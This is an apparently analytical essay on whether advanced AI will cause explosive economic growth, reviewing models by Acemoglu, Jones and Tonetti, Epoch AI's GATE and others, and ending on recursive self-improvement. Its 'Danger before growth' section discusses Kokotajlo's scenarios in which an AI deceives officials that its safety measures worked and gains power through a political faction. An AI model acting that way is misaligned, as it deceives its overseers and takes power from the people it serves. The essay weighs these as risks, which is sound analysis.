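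Steady growth in recent decades counts against Roodman's equation, in which the growth rate should keep rising. It is less of a problem for Hanson's general picture, in which the growth rate can stay level for a long time between jumps. But this makes his picture harder to test, since both he and his critics would expect a level growth rate until shortly before any jump.

Both men also depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. To estimate output before about 1800, researchers mostly multiply a rough population figure by an income close to subsistence. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each. If world population was 200 million in AD 1 and 400 million in 1500, it took 1,500 years to double. If it was really 300 million in AD 1, it was growing at a rate that would double it in about 3,600 years. An error of that size could make growth seem to accelerate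 when it didn't, or hide a real acceleration.

A good explanation of why growth sped up would be more useful than a better curve. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, but this doesn't identify what the next one needs. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. New ideas have also become harder to find, so a growing number of researchers has only kept the growth rate steady since about 1880.

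If Davidson is right, whether AI is more like electricity or the start of industry depends on what it can do. If AI can replace workers and researchers, extra output could pay for more AIs, which would produce more ideas, and the old loop could start again. If it can only help people with some of their tasks, it would resemble electricity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open how much weight to give the long record relative to the recent one, but allows that machines able to substitute for human labour might undo a slowdown caused by falling birth rates. Economic models of automation examine how strong the loop would be and which weak links might stop it.

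### Why electricity took so long

Even a technology that could raise output enormously may take decades to do so. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David explains that factory owners waited to switch to electricity because replacing a steam- or water-powered plant that still worked didn't pay. Suppose a new electric plant cost $50,000 and saved $2,000 a year, and the owner could borrow at 5%. The interest alone would be $2,500 a year, so he would do better to keep the old plant. But once the old plant wore out and he had to spend $40,000 on a replacement anyway, electricity would cost only $10,000 extra. The interest on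 that would be $500 a year, less than the $2,000 he would save, so he would switch.

Many owners who did switch gained little at first. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, and these owners replaced only the engine, with an electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

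In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says this took 40 years. He adds that factories also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers, and that governments had to write new labour laws.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related delay, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company's hundred employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The company assigns ten of them to redesign the business around AI, and output falls to $9 million. The redesign is an investment, but the accounts don't record it as one, so the company appears 10% less productive. When the redesign is finished and the ten return to their normal work, output rises to $12 million. The company suddenly appears a third more productive, although part of the gain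 is a return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

The J-curve explains how AI could be valuable before it raises measured productivity. But a company that put ten people on a useless AI project would show the same dip in productivity. Economists therefore can't infer from weak productivity figures that a boom is coming. They would need some measure of what companies are building in the meantime.

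### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the comparison with electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they argue that this will happen only as fast as people and institutions can adapt.

They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrated in his lecture with computer programming. First, developers improve the underlying models. Second, companies turn the models into products, such as agents that write code. Third, programmers learn to use these products well, and discover that casually accepting whatever the agent writes is a poor way to build serious software. Fourth, whole organisations and industries change. Businesses might stop buying software made for millions of users and have AI write programs for each team. Narayanan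 expects this last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in programming.

Faster progress in the laboratory shortens only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025), so a disappointing or impressive new model shouldn't change anyone's opinion of their view. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious to everyone.

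*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because an economy entering one of Hanson's new eras would also start slowly, just as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal technology. The difference would show only later, in whether AI began to remove the delays itself. A sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory and train its workers, which an electric motor couldn't do, but legislatures would still have to pass any new labour laws.

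Narayanan's position on self-improving AI seems to have shifted. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. They also thought researchers were nowhere near that point. In July 2026 Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He was still not very worried, arguing that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. But his condition makes evidence about the speed of AI research directly relevant to a theory that he and Kapoor had designed not to depend on it.

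### What AI had changed by 2026

In mid-2026, despite AI's progress in mathematics and programming, most people were still doing the same jobs in much the same way, and neither employment nor productivity had changed dramatically.

In 2021 Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the doomers' side, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of what he expected from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. His predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technical progress is easier to predict than what people will do with it.

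In programming, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. We would expect this if testing, review and decisions about what to build had become the weak links. It might also mean that much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. More capable AI could strengthen some of these links by testing its own work, so the gap may not last.

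Counting users is less informative. The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. A law firm can answer yes if one clerk uses it to tidy up letters, or if the firm has reorganised all its work around it. A rising number of users shows early adoption, but it is weak evidence of progress in Narayanan's last stage, where he expects the large gains.

Two explanations could account for why so little had changed. Regulation, old equipment, habits and the other obstacles that slowed electricity may have delayed AI's effects. Or extra intelligence may have diminishing returns in many kinds of work, because the limit is how much anybody can find out. For example, a brilliant doctor still has to wait for the results of a blood test. If delay is the main cause, a large effect may still be coming. The effect may stay modest if the main cause is diminishing returns, although companies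 could still gain a great deal by running millions of AIs at once. The evidence up to 2026 is compatible with either explanation.

### Danger before growth

Many doomers could accept everything above about factories and software companies, but they deny that it makes AI safe. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might come when a company releases a dangerous system, when it finishes training one, or even earlier.

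Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. But they might require different abilities, and each would come after its own delay, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time. Kokotajlo compares using economic growth to predict AI with using global temperature to predict fossil fuel use.

AI might become dangerous before it speeds up the whole economy, and cost is one reason. To speed up the whole economy, AIs have to be cheaper than the workers they replace, and someone has to build the robots and factories they need. No shop would pay $10,000 an hour for an AI to answer customers' emails, but a political faction might gladly pay that for an AI that was a better strategist than any human. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single AI costing a million dollars a day becomes the power behind such a faction.

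An AI already working for a government might only have to persuade officials that its safety measures had succeeded and that people who wanted more were paranoid. Plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already. If officials believed it, the AI could take its time over everything else, and might not need to win a war or an election.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still on roughly its ancient trend, and growth didn't clearly pick up until about 1850. The example shows that power can shift decisively long before growth speeds up. It is weaker evidence that such a shift would go unnoticed, because the conquests as a whole took about two centuries and were highly visible.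 Kokotajlo warns against relying too heavily on the analogy.

One objection is that there are far more ways for an AI to be useful than to take over the world, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable rise in world growth might require AI to automate 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then it might also have learned enough to cause a point of no return. This shows that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, but not that it's likely to. He says that the arguments aren't conclusive, and that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up.

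The reply also implies that people would see a lot of useful AI beforehand, even if world output didn't show it. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than output. He would also check whether there are smaller failures that people could learn from, and whether progress is spread over many projects or concentrated in a few. So his argument rules out world output as evidence, but people could still detect the danger in other ways.

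Growth figures may give little warning even if Hanson is right. In his simulation of a new era that becomes noticeable in 2041, growth that year is only 6% faster than before, so a rate of 4% would become about 4.2%. Within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Kokotajlo describes a similar jump, from 3% a year to 300%, in a world where useful inventions accumulate for years before anyone uses them. In either case, anyone who waited for 30% growth before taking precautions would have very little time.

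Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. This argument is persuasive for harms that grow with the number of users. An AI that gives bad medical advice will hurt few people if few doctors use it, and hospitals can learn from the early mistakes. The argument is much less persuasive for an AI that can break into computers, because it can do harm without any customers. A company that runs such a system in its own laboratory has deployed it in one sense, but nobody has to rebuild a factory or pass a law first.

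Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence against forecasts that a very capable AI will cause explosive growth or mass unemployment within a year or two. It also weakens takeover scenarios in which AIs already run most factories, power stations and armies, because handing those over to AIs would be slow. But it doesn't show how quickly AI is improving, or what one system could do from one data centre.

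Narayanan and Kapoor also separate these questions, saying that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety. Their safety argument rests mainly on the claim that controlling AI isn't especially hard and doesn't require first giving it the right goals. The history of electricity is little help in judging that claim, because factory owners never had to control motors that might resist them.

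## How much growth would automating work produce?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would be nearly a quadrillion dollars, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most forecasters divide work into tasks and estimate how output changes when machines take over some of them. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how soon it will do so, and how much the remaining tasks will limit output. They also disagree about whether AI will only make existing work cheaper or will, in effect, greatly enlarge the workforce.

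### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result that when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity rises by roughly that part's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage saving. For example, if a bakery spends $5 of every $100 on packing and cuts that cost by 20%, it saves $1 in every $100, so its productivity rises by about 1%.

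He thinks AI can affect tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of GDP. AI reduces the labour cost of such a task by 27%, but labour accounts for only 53.5% of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14%. A 14% saving on 4.6% of the economy raises total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

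The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists both sets of inputs. The last column here shows how the forecast grows as Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace Acemoglu's one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
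|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

None of these changes is extreme by itself, but multiplying them makes the forecast ten times as large. Most of the difference comes from the first two inputs, which concern how widely companies will use AI. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors applied a similar formula to the six years up to 2030, with gains of 0.7% in a modest scenario, 3.1% in a substantial one and 13.4% in an extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, companies use it for 60% of the work in them, and the cost of that work falls by more than half.

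Acemoglu's inputs are based on early AI. The 27% averages the savings from two studies of early chatbots, one of professional writers and one of customer-service staff, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision. These were reasonable choices in 2024, but they provide little evidence about systems that can write software for hours without help. Readers can enter newer estimates in the calculator, and the formula still works as long as the affected part of the economy is fairly small.

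Other institutions' forecasts were higher than Acemoglu's. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years after most businesses adopt it. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that the OECD estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points in 2025. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so these figures should be somewhat higher than Acemoglu's even if all the forecasters agreed about AI.

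Some critics object to what the formula leaves out. According to Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, the economist Tyler Cowen says the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes that AI will not do anything new. The formula covers a company that uses AI to write the same letters more cheaply, but not one that uses it to invent a new material. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses research and development in a single sentence, even though wider use of AI in research could double productivity growth.

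AI probably would not double growth through research alone. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that spending on research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. If AI doubled that contribution and changed nothing else, productivity would grow a fifth faster. For a much larger effect, AI would have to either multiply research many times over or take over ordinary work throughout the economy.

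### Weak links

Suppose ten teams take turns carrying a parcel ten miles, and each team covers one mile in an hour. A machine then makes nine of the miles instantaneous, so the journey takes one hour instead of ten, and the parcel travels ten times as fast on average. The last mile is a weak link because it still takes one team an hour, however good the machine is. But if the nine idle teams join the last one, and together they cover that mile ten times as fast, the journey takes six minutes. The parcel then travels a hundred times as fast as it did at first.

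The same arithmetic applies to an economy if its tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If half of all tasks become free, output doubles when workers stay where they are and quadruples when the displaced workers move to the other tasks. If 90% become free, output rises tenfold when workers stay and a hundredfold when they move.

If automation makes a share *b* of tasks unlimited and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *b*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) when workers stay in their original tasks. When they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, the factor is (1/(1 − *b*))^(1/(1 − *σ*)). Both formulas require an elasticity below 1. At 1 or above, making even one task unlimited would make output unlimited.

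| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Automating the last few tasks raises output far more than automating the first few. Going from 90% to 99% of the economy adds more than automating the first half, so two people who agree about nearly all the technology can still disagree enormously about growth if one expects AI to stop at 90% and the other expects it to automate everything. Growth also depends heavily on whether workers can change jobs. An accountant whose job disappears may be able to help look after the elderly, but probably can't become a surgeon.

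In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a related problem, now called Baumol's cost disease. A Mozart quartet needs four players for about half an hour, just as it did in Mozart's day. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying such services, industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of total spending. Suppose half of all spending goes to factories whose productivity grows by 4% a year, and half to services whose productivity doesn't grow. Overall productivity then grows by 2% a year. If services later take 80% of spending, it grows by only 0.8%, even though factory productivity still grows by 4%.

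Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They showed that bottlenecks could limit the effect of automation on growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Computers have behaved much as Baumol would expect. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% (Jones and Tonetti 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). As computing became plentiful, its price fell so far that people spent a smaller share of their income on it. This is good evidence that computing is a poor substitute for everything else. Whether the same will be true of AI is less clear, because the computers of 2000 could do only a narrow range of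 tasks, and the main question about AI is how much wider its range will become.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have mattered in the past and forecast how much they will matter for AI. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based mainly on research into how easily machines replace labour in aggregate. The preferred estimate of that aggregate elasticity in one review of many studies is 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between individual tasks, because part of the measured substitution comes from handing whole tasks over to machines.

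They also needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No such record exists, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. Across American business, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would automate half of them in about 41 years. In computer manufacturing the rate was 4.2%, so automating half would take 17 years.

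The results suggest that past growth depended on giving machines more and more tasks. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If companies had used improved machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces more ideas, and more ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth gradually speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, though, as with Roodman's curve, something would have to stop the growth before then. Even in this case, the explosion occurs only once machines take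 over the last weak links.

They also give examples of how little partial automation might raise output. If AI could do everything that software now does, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3, because software is about 2% of the American economy. They take the mental work that people do on computers to be a third of the economy. If AI did all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. But this assumes that the people who used to do that work do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a rise of nearly half, even with no extra machines.

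Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to measure the rate of automation a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The simulations have also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to an earlier draft in which a growth explosion might become detectable only some time after 2100.

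Coey accepts the work as an account of past growth, but doubts that we can learn much from it about AI. For instance, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas help with tasks in general, but companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is slowing them down. A drug company whose trials take eight years will look for ways to run faster trials. But companies had the same reasons before AI, so the past rate of automation already includes some of the results.

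Coey also points out that AI may change quantities that Jones and Tonetti treat as fixed, such as how easily researchers build on earlier work. He suggests adding digital workers to the model, since slow-growing human labour is its main limit on growth. Jones and Tonetti could reply that their model already counts a machine able to do a worker's tasks as capital. If digital workers could do everything, the economy would have no human tasks left, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode in that case.

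The main disagreement may be about when AI will be able to do the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, says that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Past data can't settle this, because they don't cover a machine that could attempt any mental task. They also don't show that such a machine will soon be able to rewire an old house or run a kindergarten class, two of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

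### Workers that people can copy

The argument for explosive growth starts from the fact that people can build more AIs. Suppose an AI worker, with its computer and robot body, costs $100,000 to build and produces $50,000 of goods a year after repairs. If its owner spends $30,000 of that on more AI workers, the AI workforce and its output grow by 30% a year. Companies can't increase the number of human workers this way. They can only buy more machines for the people they have, and each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

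In this example growth is fast but steady. It speeds up if some of the new workers do research, which is how Davidson thinks the old loop between output and ideas could restart. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) developed the argument further and identified three possible causes of explosive growth: a workforce of AIs could bring back the increasing returns that research provides, the workforce could grow very rapidly, and the switch from human to machine labour could itself raise output hugely in a short time.

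A large gain produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. In the weak-links example, freeing 90% of tasks raised output a hundredfold when workers moved. Output would grow by about 10% a year if that change took 50 years, and by 58% a year if it took ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They conclude that AI able to do most human work could plausibly make growth ten times faster, but they don't claim to be confident that it will.

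Epoch AI built a larger model, GATE, to connect investment in AI with growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI is capable of 30% of all economically useful tasks, and that growth of 30% requires AI to be capable of about 50% to 70% of them. They had expected weak links to limit growth more.

This looks inconsistent with Jones and Tonetti, who get a total gain of less than 20% from unlimited mental work. Part of the reason is that GATE's standard settings imply an elasticity of about 0.6, twice theirs. The speed of automation also matters. Suppose all tasks are equally important, 30% of them can be done in unlimited amounts, and workers move to the rest. By a simple formula, output then rises by a factor of about 2.5 at an elasticity of 0.6 and 1.7 at 0.3. If this takes five years, growth averages about 20%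 a year at the higher elasticity and 11% at the lower. If it takes 50 years, it adds less than 2% a year at either. GATE is much more complicated than this formula, but the comparison suggests that the speed of automation matters more than the exact elasticity.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe GATE's precise numbers. Its standard settings imply growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. To slow growth down, they assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and that workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. With all three assumptions, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

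GATE's results for investment are harder to accept. They imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners promised for their Stargate data centres. Adding the first two obstacles reduces the ideal investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, still far more than the world spends. Either investors missed an extraordinary opportunity or they know about obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't identify the main cause of the gap. They reasonably conclude that people shouldn't be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen, but a model that gets today's investment so wrong is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

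Saving can also affect growth a lot. If the owner of the AI worker spent only $10,000 a year on new ones, growth would be 10% instead of 30%. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation produces growth of 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*.

### What could hold growth back

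The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, debated such models in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* Clancy warned that every model simplifies, and that people can be less sure the simplifications are harmless the further they take a model from the conditions it was designed for. Besiroglu replied that the acceleration he has in mind isn't so far from past experience, citing the same two accelerations as Hanson and the many countries that have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones.

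Clancy's warning applies to both sides, because Jones and Tonetti also have to assume that relationships that held for earlier technologies, such as tractors and spreadsheets, will hold for AI. But it weakens forecasts of 30% growth more, because they depend on a model staying accurate in conditions no economist has observed.

Regulation is one obstacle. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics expects AI to be about as important as the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts Silicon Valley's growth forecasts. He told Mounk in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that however many cancer drugs AI invents, they will still need years of trials and official approval.

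But a delay only postpones growth. If laboratories begin ten times as many drug trials each year, and each trial takes eight years, ten times as many will finish each year after that delay. Trials would limit growth permanently only if something they need ran short, such as patients, doctors or officials to read the results. Competition between countries might also weaken regulation. If one country grew by 30% a year and another by 3%, the first country's output relative to the second's would increase tenfold in a decade, putting great pressure on the slower country to change its laws. Carlsmith's examples of nuclear power and human cloning suggest that this pressure might not be enough. A few countries with permissive laws could raise world growth without the rest, but only if they could import or produce the necessary chips, minerals and machinery.

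Physical capital could also slow growth. AI can't look after patients or lay bricks without robots, which have to be built first. Besiroglu's examples of catch-up growth show that a country can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough for output to grow by more than 10% a year. They don't show how fast a country can grow when it has nobody to copy. A poor country can buy a proven design for a steelworks, while the first factories that run without people would need a lot of expensive trial and error. AI and robots might eventually do that work, but factories that depend on human workers will have to build the first generation of robots. GATE has no explicit limit for robotics, which is one of the criticisms that Potlogea and Ho accept.

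More output usually requires more energy. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with the economy, it would equal all of that sunlight in around 35 years. Explosive growth on Earth would therefore have to end quite soon unless output came to need much less energy, but the economy could expand enormously first. A more immediate limit is how quickly power stations and electricity lines can be built. Owners of AI workers can pay for more power stations and lines, but they also have to find sites, get permission and wait for electrical transformers.

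People may also want other people to do certain things for them even if machines can do them equally well. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls such work the relational sector. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects workers to move from producing what machines can make to services whose value depends on the person providing them, such as live performance. He compares this shift to the movement of 40% of the American workforce off farms.

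Demand for human services could greatly limit growth. Suppose people spend 80% of their income on human services whose output doesn't grow, and 20% on machine-made goods whose output grows by 50% a year. Total output then grows by only about 10% a year. As machines improve, a larger share of spending may go to the services they can't provide, as in Baumol's account of musicians.

Philip Trammell, who leads economic research at Epoch AI, examines the same idea in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* He shows that even a very mild preference for human services could keep most income in the hands of workers. The number of machines can grow without limit, but there is at most one worker for each person. If doubling the supply of a machine-made good cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, people spend less on that good in total.

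Trammell nevertheless thinks this probably won't happen. Many things besides human services may stay scarce and take up people's spending, and some machine-made goods may remain valuable however many there are. Human services also take time to enjoy, and a concert is less appealing if it means giving up an evening with something far better that a machine has made. His argument makes it less likely that demand for human services will keep growth low. But other scarce goods, such as land by the sea, would slow growth in the same way if people spent most of their money on them, whether or not the money went to workers.

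### A surge in capability without an explosion in growth

By late 2026, AI had affected the American economy mainly through spending on AI itself. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. These estimates exclude any gain from using AI. Furman believes that using AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs debatable.

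In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that AI's effects on productivity appear small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the widespread use of generative AI. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Acemoglu would have expected small effects, but so would Jones and Tonetti, who think the large effects come late, and supporters of explosive growth who think AI can't yet do enough tasks.

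In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Imas and his co-author, the economist Ben Moll, write that they think AI's capabilities are already exploding and will continue to, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, which now grow by about 2%, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they aren't making a forecast.

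They advise people to consider how rich they expect to be before thinking about growth rates. For Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years, incomes would have to grow by an average of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, Americans would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. These comparisons show how large a change rapid growth would bring, but they can't show that a forecast of it is false. An American in 1820 might have laughed at a forecast that average income would rise almost thirtyfold over the next two centuries, but it did.

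Moll and Imas agree that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion, because automation replaces scarce labour with capital that companies can keep adding. But they think five further assumptions have to hold in reality:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on scarce goods or human services.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
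4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy too much of the economy.
5. AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be only a 17% chance that all five were true. But they probably aren't independent. An AI that could automate most research could probably help automate much other work, so Soares's complaint about multiplying probabilities applies here too. The fifth assumption also seems less necessary than the others. In GATE, total factor productivity doesn't grow, but output still grows by more than 20% a year because the number of AI workers grows so fast. The first assumption is much more necessary, because even a hundredfold gain isn't explosive if companies take 50 years to achieve it.

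Moll and Imas have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet could prove them wrong about a very early explosion, but it won't test most of their claims. They could still win if growth reached 12% in 2032, which would contradict their argument, or if an explosion came in 2036, after the bet had ended.

Their fourth assumption allows for an AI that holds growth down by doing damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains why weak links might make this worse. If output needs every link in a chain, improving one link adds little, but breaking one can do great damage. An AI better than any human at software engineering might add only a few percent to output, as in his calculation with Tonetti. But somebody could use the same AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and weak links would not delay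 that.

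## Could AI research speed itself up until it runs away?

Unlike a better tractor, a better AI can help its developers build its successor. In 1965 I.J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

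His conclusion also needs a premise about how much better each new machine would be than the last. If the first machine designed one that was 10% better, that machine designed one that was 5% better again, and the percentage gain kept halving, no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

Yudkowsky took up this problem in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what return a mind would get from working to improve itself, and whether that return would shrink as the easy improvements ran out. Economists had long asked a similar question about human research, and in their models the answer depends on how two numbers compare.

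### Do ideas get harder faster than research grows?

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(−*b*) × *R*^*k*

where *c* is a constant. The number *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 29%, unless effort rises. The number *k* measures the return to more effort. If *k* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 41%.

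While people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AIs do the research, better software also increases research effort. In the simplest case *R* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*k* − *b*), and progress speeds up only if *k* is greater than *b*. The table shows how many months each doubling of software quality takes if the first takes a year.

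| Doubling | *k* − *b* = 0.3 | *k* = *b* | *k* − *b* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Tenth | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |
| First ten together | 56 | 120 | 363 |

If the difference is 0.3, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 64 months. If the difference is −0.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

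No real series of doublings could continue forever. By the thirtieth doubling in the explosive case, software quality would have to double in about 21 hours, which leaves little time to train a large model and find out whether it works. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. But an explosion could be dangerous even if it eventually stopped. If a limit stopped progress after ten doublings, software would be about a thousand times better. Reaching that point would take under five years with a difference of 0.3 and about thirty years with −0.3.

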